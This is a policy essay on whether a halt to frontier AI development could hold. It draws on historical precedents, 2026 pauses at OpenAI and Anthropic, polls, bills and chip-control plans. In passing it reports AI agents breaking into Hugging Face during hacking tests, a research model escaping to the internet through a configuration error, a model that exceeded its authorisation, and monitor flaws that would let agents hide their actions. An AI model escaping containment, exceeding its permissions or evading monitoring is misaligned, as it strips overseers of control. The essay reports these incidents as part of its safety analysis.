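If people would not have wanted a technology anyway, its absence is weak evidence that they can restrain it. Supersonic passenger flight is mostly such a case. Concorde carried about a hundred people and burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and only the British and French national airlines ever bought it. The ban on supersonic flight over land made its prospects worse, but a cheap supersonic airliner could still have made money over the oceans.

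Human cloning is only slightly better evidence. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and few parents would accept such odds for a child. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos tested, so few need heritable editing. A government that hoped to breed smarter citizens would have to wait twenty years to learn whether the edits had worked. The bans have therefore faced little pressure. He Jiankui tried to edit embryos anyway, and he succeeded with a small team.

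Many governments wanted nuclear weapons, and some spent huge sums on getting them. States that gave up their programmes often did so in exchange for protection or under pressure from an ally, so they must have stopped for reasons other than a lack of interest.

Nuclear power is harder to judge, because people disagree about why it is expensive. According to the Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, proponents of new reactor designs won over the American and British governments in the 2000s by promising costs of $1,500 to $2,000 per kilowatt, far below what builders were then achieving. This suggests that reactors were a worse product than their supporters claimed. The American Enterprise Institute's *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power* instead blames American policy, arguing that nuclear power becomes economical when a country builds the same design repeatedly with few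 delays, as France and South Korea have.

Heninger estimates that under better rules nuclear electricity could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than electricity from coal. The United States uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, so replacing coal with nuclear for a fifth of that would save about $16 billion a year (0.8 billion × $20). The direct saving over natural gas would be marginal. Once gas became cheap, American power companies had little financial reason to fight for reactors, whatever the rules were.

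Cost and restraint are also hard to separate because restraint can raise costs. A country that stops building reactors, for example, stops learning how to build them more cheaply. AI Impacts argues that this happened to nuclear power from about 1970. Opponents can then cite the high price as a reason not to build more.

With the recent growth of AI, companies with a great deal of money now want nuclear power. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) describes efforts to speed up the approval and construction of nuclear plants to power data centres, and warns that they raise serious safety concerns. If these efforts succeed, the long American pause in building reactors will have lasted only until demand was strong enough to end it.

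### Forgotten restraint and hidden cheating

Maas thinks his list is too short, because people forget the dangerous weapons that nobody built. When they do hear of an abandoned project, they may assume it would never have worked. They are sometimes right, but the assumption makes restraint look rarer than it was.

Secrecy can make past efforts to hold back technologies look more successful than they were. In 1985 a historian might have listed biological weapons among the great successes of arms control, because the Soviet Union was still hiding its programme. Some entries on today's lists of technologies that were held back could be wrong for the same reason. The risk is greatest for technologies that a small group can develop without building anything large, and low for those that are hard to hide, such as supersonic airliners.

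The three collections are also biased because their collectors all went looking for restraint. This is a reasonable way to show that restraint can happen, but not how often it does. To estimate that, someone would have to list all the technologies that looked both valuable and dangerous in, say, 1950, without knowing what became of them, and then count how many were held back. None of the collections began with such a list. Their dozens of cases therefore refute the claim that valuable technologies always get built, but they don't give a probability that a halt to AGI would hold.

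### How much the cases resemble AI

A case is more relevant to AI if the technology also offered large profits or military power, and if it was about as easy to see, enter and copy. These ratings are rough, and they refer to the time when people were trying to hold each technology back:

| Technology | Commercial value | Military value | Visibility | Cost of entry | Ease of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
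| Recombinant DNA | Low at first, high later | Uncertain | Low | Low | High |
| Human cloning and heritable editing | Low | Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Biological weapons | None | Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| Nuclear weapons | None | Very high | High | Very high | Low |
| Civil nuclear power | High | Indirect | Very high | Very high | Low |
| Supersonic passenger flight | Low | Low | Very high | Very high | Low |
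| Frontier AI | Very high | High | High for data centres, low for their purpose | Very high, but falling for a given capability | Very high once the weights are out |

No case matches AI on both commercial and military value. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), who studied historical attempts at arms control, argue that success depends partly on how useful a weapon is compared with how horrible people think it is. Few people find chatbots horrible, and many find them useful every day. Maas adds that people found it easier to give up technologies that would take years to develop, had an uncertain payoff and earned nothing during development. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each new model. Heninger's $16 billion a year would have been spread over millions of electricity customers, whereas the revenue from an AI model goes to the company that built it.

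Daley thinks AI is easier to monitor than biotechnology because large training runs are conspicuous. But the same data centre may also do permitted work, and an inspector who checked which it was doing could learn valuable secrets. AI is therefore harder to monitor than missile silos, which satellites can count, but easier than the fermenters used in biotechnology.

The high cost of building frontier AI also makes restraint easier for now. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that arms control is harder to sustain when more parties have access to the technology and when one party's cheating gives the others a reason to cheat. Few parties can build frontier AI or a nuclear bomb, but the cost of building AI of a given capability falls several-fold every few years, unlike the cost of enriching uranium.

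The nuclear record would also not be good enough for AGI. Suppose five developers were trying to build it and each had a 70 per cent chance of giving up, about the share of nuclear programmes that stopped short of a bomb. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all five gave up would be 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. In practice each decision would influence the others, which could raise or lower that figure. AI Impacts makes a similar point by comparing AI with nuclear power. Two reactors are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so stopping most of them removes most of the danger, but a single very powerful AI system might endanger everyone.

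Civil nuclear power is better evidence about AI than recombinant DNA, supersonic flight or human cloning. Voters and regulators in rich countries held back a useful technology for decades, at a cost of billions of dollars a year. But they did so one country at a time, and reactors elsewhere kept running, so the case is evidence that a national halt can last, but weak evidence about a worldwide one. Recombinant DNA is useful evidence only for a short pause early in a field, when a few laboratories do the work and most of the people in it agree to stop. AI research had passed that stage before 2026. Supersonic flight and human cloning are weak evidence because there was too little demand for them.

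Nuclear non-proliferation is the strongest precedent for worldwide restraint on something that governments badly wanted. The treaty came more than twenty years after the first bomb. Hatz reports one explanation, that a deal became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Non-proliferation also depended on a physical material that, unlike a model's weights, could not be downloaded. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if a catastrophically dangerous model existed, governments would have to monitor even small clusters of chips capable of running it, and that it would cost far less never to train one. So the nuclear precedent applies mainly to the period before anyone has built such a model. If the model were built and its weights leaked, the closer precedent would be biological weapons, which a state can make in secret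 with ordinary equipment.

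## What companies, voters and governments have slowed so far

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) Since then OpenAI and Anthropic have each held back some of their own work. In all of these cases the company's own leaders made the decision:

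| Company | What it held back | How long | What went on meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Part of the training that prepares its latest models for release | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | Sales of existing models |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Sales of existing models, and rivals' work |
| OpenAI, October | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Beyond the planned October date | Training of other models |
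| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Use of existing models, including for research |
| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model to improve its successors | 14 days per model | The same research, with older models |

### OpenAI's pauses

The August pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. OpenAI restarted its largest planned such run on 28 August, by its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing the model Astra six days later. If the pause delayed Astra at all, it was probably by weeks.

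The September pause followed another escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said the agents had reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the set-up of its own services. It fixed these and resumed training on 1 October.

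The pause was useful because engineers found and fixed real flaws, but OpenAI decided for itself when its defences were good enough. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, published weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the repairs.

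OpenAI's rivals did not pause with it. Two days after the pause began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, the model that put Anthropic clearly ahead. OpenAI has since said the pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Shelving the release protected the public from that risk, but OpenAI could still use the model in its own research.

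### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. He said he wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, the company has so far found over 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

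Moving researchers to security could matter more than postponing the run. The net delay may be less than six weeks, because methods keep improving before the run starts. But researchers working on security are not improving those methods. If they stay in their new jobs after January, progress towards more capable models could remain slower than it would have been.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors seemed untroubled, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and one day's price is weak evidence, but the rise gives other executives no reason to think that a short delay hurts a company's share price. Anthropic can also recover some of the cost by renting out the chips it would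 have used for training.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company had kept releasing models in the months before, including updates to its most capable lines, Mythos and Fable.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) explains that after Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier", staff will have to wait two weeks before using it for research that would make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei calls the rule experimental and says the wait could grow. He has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days.

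The wait delays progress by much less than its length, because researchers can go on using the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 20 per cent faster than the old one does. Researchers would need 11.7 days with the new model to do what takes 14 days with the old one, so a 14-day wait would delay them by 2.3 days. A 90-day wait would delay them by 15 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the delays would be 7 days and 45 days. The rule would therefore delay progress most when models are improving fastest, which is when people would most want it to work, and would do little to slow the steady progress of an ordinary year.

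### Why Amodei wants a speed limit but not a pause

In June 2026 Anthropic sounded more open to a pause. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, two of its senior staff, wrote that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human oversight. SiliconANGLE (2026) described their post as a call for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or at least slow the development of frontier models. But according to the sentence quoted in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a personal blog post, Anthropic wanted only the option to slow or temporarily stop development so that society and alignment research could keep up. Anthropic promised to spend the following months working out with governments, researchers and rivals whether a coordinated slowdown could work, according to Scientific American.

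Some readers suspected a sales pitch. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were all joining a "hype train". Another complaint, made in the blog post, is that a pause would suit a company whose existing products already bring in billions. The November delay is some evidence against that suspicion, since it bound Anthropic but not its competitors.

By November, Amodei was calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

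The first reason is an objection to stopping alone, and it would lose most of its force if China joined a verifiable pause. The second is a real cost, but a pause would delay the benefits rather than forfeit them unless it were permanent. The third depends on how much time safety work needs. If it needs years, the belief that people can build AI safely is a reason to take those years. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the third reason more than he argues for it.

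Amodei does want a law, however, and he thinks it should contain at least these five elements:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, including those they use only internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- A speed limit, the 60- to 90-day wait, would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
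- The law would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

The last of these could become a pause. If a company's next model were due to cross a threshold and its safety work had fallen behind, the company would be legally required to stop training until that work was done. Amodei's disagreement with people who want a pause is therefore narrower than his phrase suggests. They want development to stop now and resume when it is safe, while he wants it to continue until it becomes too dangerous. His approach depends heavily on whether anyone can recognise that moment and on who sets the thresholds.

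His objection about authoritarian states also applies to a speed limit, since China would not have to obey it. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If every 90-day wait set American companies back a full 90 days, two waits would use up a six-month lead. Amodei's answer, which Mowshowitz reports and agrees with, is that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. In the example above, where a new model speeds up research by a fifth, a 90-day wait sets a company back only 15 days. It would then take a dozen waits to use up a six-month lead, but the rule would also do little to slow AI development.

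Amodei would let states pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas, and would keep companies liable for harm even if they had obeyed the federal rules. Mowshowitz supports both positions but thinks Anthropic's idea of good practice is still "woefully inadequate". He also doubts its strategy of leading the industry by example. Amodei admits the tension in this strategy, which requires Anthropic to stay ahead of its rivals and so pushes them to go faster.

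### OpenAI's proposed ceiling

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal on the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's summary, their reason is that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control if it were too far ahead of the people overseeing it. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds, perhaps set partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The limits could rise as safety measures improved and people became more capable.

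This is in one way a bigger concession than Amodei's, because a ceiling could permanently keep a company from going beyond a certain level, while a speed limit only delays superintelligence. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. But the proposal doesn't stop anything yet. Altman calls it a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, and he expects society to decide later how much smarter than people AI should become. OpenAI also complained that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, which is a reason to want rules that bind every company.

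### Letters and statements

The first large public campaign for a pause did not achieve one. In an open letter published in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading company announced a pause, and in July Musk launched his own AI company, xAI.

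Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI may therefore have come close to doing what the signatories asked without changing its plans. A short pause achieves nothing if it forbids only work that a company was not about to do. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a voluntary delay slowed a company down if they cannot see its original schedule.

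Governments reacted more than companies did. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and the next month 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. The letter probably helped put AI risks on their agendas, though ChatGPT's release had already done much of that. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

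In October 2025 the same institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that this could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. This demand is narrower than the 2023 one because it does not cover weaker systems, although it has no fixed end date. More than 100,000 people have signed the statement, but developers have continued their work.

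In July 2026, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self improvement*, more than 1,300 employees from every American company at the frontier signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter on social media. This required little of them, because the employees had asked for the means of slowing down rather than for a slowdown. Still, two months later Amodei published his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and by the end of November Anthropic had a waiting period. Employees have an advantage over other petitioners because their companies cannot easily replace them. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that competitors took more interest in the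 practice when they heard this.

### What voters have said

Polls find wide support for slowing AI, but the answers depend on what the pollsters ask. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published with its 2025 statement, 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either until it is proven safe and controllable or ever. The figure combines both answers, and the first is easy to choose because hardly anyone favours building something before it is safe. The institute campaigns for a ban, which is another reason to read the wording closely.

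David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who campaigns for an indefinite international moratorium, cites newer polls in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026). He writes that Americans of all political stripes now favour a pause, and that most would support American companies pausing alone until Congress acts, including 70 per cent of Democrats. If so, voters have been less persuaded than politicians by the warning that China would carry on. But Krueger does not give the wording of the questions. Support for a policy often falls when a question mentions its drawbacks, and a reader cannot tell whether the pollsters mentioned any, such as lost jobs or a smaller lead over China.

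In the midterm elections of November 2026, 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry, according to Krueger. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for an immediate moratorium on building data centres. In New Hampshire, Governor Kelly Ayotte also called for an immediate moratorium and won re-election.

The election results alone do not support Krueger's conclusion that voters want a pause on AI itself. A data centre can raise electricity bills and spoil a neighbourhood, so a resident who likes AI but wants the building put somewhere else would vote the same way as one who fears extinction. The measures were also on the ballot only where somebody had put them there, probably in places where opposition was already strong. And governors win or lose for many reasons. But the elections are good evidence that a politician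 can oppose the AI industry's expansion and win, even in Texas, and that could change what other politicians dare to propose.

Their direct effect on AI development will probably be small at first. Hinojosa cannot act until she takes office in January 2027, and a moratorium on construction leaves existing data centres running. Companies can also build in other states or abroad. If enough places refused to let them build, compute would grow more slowly, but this would affect hospitals and schools that use AI as well as frontier training.

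### What governments have done

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei sees it as support for steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It does not limit training, though a company might decide to stop if auditors discovered a danger.

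After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November. Neither country has to slow down for now, but a hotline could stop an accident from growing into a crisis, and officials who talk regularly may find it easier to negotiate a limit later.

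The bill from Sanders and Casar would do far more. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Sanders presented it on 23 September. Besides permanently banning superintelligence, the bill would create a Cabinet-level department for AI and pause the development of advanced AI until federal safety regulations exist, according to Common Dreams. The pause would end once officials had written the rules, whether or not the rules worked. Congress could prolong it for years by disagreeing about the rules, or end it quickly with weak ones.

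If Congress does not pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to introduce it again. They will have a better chance then, because Democrats won control of Congress in the midterms. Sanders has called on the new majority to pause advanced AI development, ban superintelligence and stop the building of data centres nationwide. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to act before 2027. But Trump can still veto a bill, as Punto Informatico points out. Supporters would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override him, which would require many Republicans. His Treasury Secretary had ruled out a pause three weeks before the accord.

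### Whether the field has slowed

None of this has visibly slowed the field. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. That finding covers a year in which employees, politicians and executives called for restraint more loudly than ever, but it came too early to reflect Anthropic's own delay, and METR did not measure OpenAI. The size of the pauses is therefore the best available guide to their effect.

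OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, and the first covered only part of its training. Even if all progress at OpenAI had stopped on those days, its models would have been delayed by less than a month. The frontier as a whole would have been delayed by less, because Anthropic kept going and was ahead for part of the time.

Anthropic's delay is larger. On the generous assumption that its models did not improve at all for six weeks of a year, they would improve at 88 per cent of their normal yearly rate, which would reduce METR's figure from 1.9 to about 1.7. METR's margin of error runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so its researchers could not detect the difference. A six-month stop in improvement, which no company has yet attempted, would reduce the figure to about 0.95, well below that range.

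## Plans that would stop AI training through control of chips

Each pause in 2026 applied to one company and lasted days or weeks, and outsiders mostly had to take that company's word for what had stopped. To bind every developer for years, governments would need something that inspectors can count, and in most plans that is chips. According to Barnett and colleagues, such plans generally limit who can have large quantities of advanced AI chips, or monitor how owners use them.

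Advanced chips are expensive as well as countable. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, costs about $40,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Frontier training also needs many chips. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Developers could in principle link many small computers instead, but the largest decentralised training run so far reached about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten.

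Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. *The Closing Window* notes that a model which needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training can run on a single cluster of a few chips. Chip controls are therefore much better at preventing new models than at stopping people from using existing ones.

### The supply chain and its chokepoints

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls the product. AI chips pass through several:

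1. A designer draws the circuits. The four largest designers of AI chips are Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.
2. A factory prints the circuits on silicon. Most of the factories for the best AI chips belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC. For the finest circuits they need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. ASML in turn depends on one German company, Zeiss, for its mirrors.
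3. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make nearly all of it.
4. A packaging plant joins the processor and the memory into one unit.
5. Server makers build the units into machines and ship them to data centres.

Memory and packaging are probably the best parts of the chip supply chain to restrict. In 2025 the four big designers of AI chips used about 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic dies (the processors themselves), according to *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation. A limit on logic dies would therefore also affect phones and laptops, whereas a limit on memory or packaging would affect almost nothing but AI.

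China has come closest to building the whole chip supply chain domestically. Fithian says China can make the second-best type of lithography machine but still buys other components abroad. *The Closing Window* adds that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. So the chokepoints for new chips will probably last for years.

They do nothing about the chips already sold. Chip Briefing's *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News* cites a New York Times estimate that the world's stock of AI chips will double about every nine months and reach about 200 million by the end of 2028, ten times the number at the time of writing. That implies about 20 million in 2026. If inspectors found 99 per cent of them, 200,000 would still be missing, about twice as many as Astra needed. The missing chips would vary in power and be scattered across many places, so nobody could simply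 connect them and use them as one cluster. Still, finding "nearly all" chips is a weaker standard than it sounds, and by the end of 2028 the same 1 per cent would be two million chips.

### The MIRI agreement

The strictest of the detailed plans comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers doubt that anyone will learn to align superintelligence before somebody builds it. They published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on the council that governs it. The coalition would then do the following:

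1. Find the existing chips. Police and intelligence agencies would use sales records, mandatory reports, power consumption and whistleblowers.
2. Gather them. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
3. Watch them. Inspectors would have continuing physical access, at least until engineers develop tamper-resistant devices that report whether a chip is training a model or running one.
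4. Follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site.
5. Limit training, by a compute cap with two thresholds.
6. Limit research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify.

The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. These limits are low. Even the higher one is a hundredth of the reporting threshold in Biden's order. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ to train its open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. Under the agreement, people could keep using both models, but no one could train new ones with that much computation.

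The limit on unmonitored chips helps enforce the higher threshold, 10²⁴ operations, more than the lower one, 10²². An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, sixteen H100s would do about 2 × 10²³ operations a year, so they would need five years to reach 10²⁴ but less than three weeks to pass 10²². The coalition would therefore rely heavily on people asking for permission for training runs below the higher threshold.

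The agreement limits research because better algorithms steadily weaken any compute cap. The coalition would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. *The Closing Window*, also from MIRI, points out that few people can advance the frontier, so others might notice if a government recruited them for a secret project. This method of detection would stop working once AI systems could do the research themselves. The research limits are the most intrusive part of the agreement, because they forbid people to pursue certain ideas, not just to own certain machines.

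The agreement would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which the MIRI researchers say might take decades. In 2025, they thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but that governments lacked the political will to do so.

### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a "hardwired pause". Three of them, Fithian, the economist Barry Eichengreen and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, summarised it in an article that Mint carried. MIRI's plan would put inspectors beside the chips, whereas this one would gradually replace the chips with others that cannot do the forbidden work:

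1. The United States and China agree to pause frontier training, each on condition that it can verify the other's compliance.
2. Factories stop making chips that can train frontier models.
3. They make inference-only chips instead, which run approved models.
4. Meanwhile, owners register their existing chips, and inspectors verify that nobody is training on them.
5. As the new chips arrive, owners retire the old ones.

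Holliday told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict the operations that training needs. The most extreme kind has a model's weights built into the silicon, so it cannot run any other model. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes an existing example, the HC1 from the Toronto start-up Taalas, which contains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with about eight billion weights. Taalas claims the chip produces text 74 times as fast as an Nvidia H200, though no independent tests had appeared.

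The HC1 needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging. If other inference-only chips were similar, governments could cut AI companies off from both and people could still get new chips for running AI. Size is an obstacle, since a model with a trillion weights would take about 125 chips at the HC1's density. Builders also cannot correct flaws in weights that are part of the silicon, although the HC1 has some ordinary memory for small add-on adjustments.

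Few companies now want chips with a built-in model, because a better model soon makes the built-in one obsolete. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue that a pause would remove this problem and so create a market for the chips that sustain the pause. The companies selling them would then have a reason to want the pause to continue.

The plan would make training slow to restart, but only once the old chips were gone. Until then, the pause would depend on a census of existing chips, much as MIRI's agreement does. Fithian is not very worried about this, because businesses report expensive equipment to the tax authorities in order to deduct its cost, so the chips have "paper trails a mile long". That is a good answer for chips owned by American companies, but not for smuggled chips or chips in a military data centre.

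The pause might last about ten years, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. Researchers could still train models for declared, open projects in internationally governed "scientific preserves".

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts and pacing proposals appear above, published its own plan in July 2026. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, call it a recommendation rather than a prediction. In their scenario superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* sets out the sequence:

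- In 2029 the two countries make a deal and stop developing new models for a time. People keep using the existing ones.
- By 2030 most other countries have joined.
- From 2030 to 2035 developers improve AI gradually, up to the level of top human experts.
- From 2035 to 2040 they hold it at that level while researchers work on alignment.
- In 2040 they start again, using trusted AI systems to check each new generation.

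Only the first and fourth steps are pauses, and most of the rest controls the pace of development. The plan would not feel like a halt to people living through it. In the scenario, AI does about 85 per cent of all labour by 2035, the economy doubles in a year, and the American government pays each citizen about $1 million a year. These figures far exceed anything on record, but the case for the plan doesn't depend on them.

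*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a five-year pause in which each side would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited clusters. Frontier developers would also have to publish their methods. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that publication would expose dangerous practices and help safety research, while data centres that serve customers would stay private.

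The plan's oddest provision gives each country a kill switch for the compute that the other builds after the deal. The switch is there because both countries go on building data centres, and either could prepare to race ahead while the deal holds. If the deal breaks down, each destroys the other's new chips, which leaves both roughly where they began. The switch would have to work even when the chips' owner wanted to prevent it, and never go off during a false alarm.

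In a long online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one participant objected that the plan would publish discoveries it ought to suppress, since somebody might find an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware. The plan's defenders replied that it does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the dangers. I think the objection has some force, because Plan A lets the world's compute keep growing, so if algorithms suddenly improved, there would be far more chips to run them on than under either of the other plans. Another participant preferred to restrict the supply of compute heavily and let algorithms improve, and guessed that this alone could gain 15 to 30 years.

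*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a different complaint: the plan is only half a deal, because it details how to make compute visible but includes no procedures for reaching decisions. In 2040, for example, somebody has to decide whether alignment is good enough to restart, and the two countries may well disagree.

The plan sets its deal in 2029, but in November 2026 Lifland, who co-wrote the plan, and his colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher for 2027. If they are right, the deal would come two years after the event it was meant to control. The project chose 2029 to make the story concrete and wants something like the plan soon.

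| | MIRI agreement | Hardwired pause | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | Frontier training, and production of chips capable of it | New models for a time from 2029; progress beyond top human experts from 2035 to 2040 |
| What continues | Use of existing models, and small training runs | Use of approved models, and declared research | Use of existing models, gradual progress up to 2035, and growth in compute |
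| Who must agree | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | The United States and China, preferably others too | The United States and China in 2029, most other countries by 2030 |
| What inspectors check | Chips, factories and researchers | Chip factories, and existing chips until owners retire them | Chips, data centres and training runs |
| Intended length | Until superintelligence is safe to build, perhaps decades | About ten years | Superintelligence delayed from 2030 to 2040 |

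### Whether inspectors could start now

All three plans require someone to distinguish permitted from forbidden work inside a data centre. David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who disclaims expertise, concludes in his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for this are not ready. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites to confirm that they are off. The tools would let owners switch the data centres back on for permitted work.

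AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* disagrees. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. This needs no new technology, but each country would have to let its rival's officials read the correspondence of its most valuable companies. That would be a large step for governments that have so far agreed only on a hotline. The plan would also do little about a secret project at a location the inspectors don't know about.

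Some useful steps are less ambitious. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. Avellar and Grunewald think all of these methods are feasible within about a year. The methods are meant for American export controls, but they could also help monitor an international agreement. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies report how much compute they use for research, safety work and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly every limit short of switching the chips off needs this, even limits that don't mention compute. For example, if a rule made companies wait before using a new model for research, a company could break it by running the model on computers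 that no one monitors.

Perfect enforcement is probably impossible, however much is spent on it. *Is a pause enforceable*, which introduces a comparison of eight verification proposals, suggests that every rule may have a breakdown point, a size below which training runs can't be caught. The rule's usefulness then depends on whether a run that small can produce anything dangerous.

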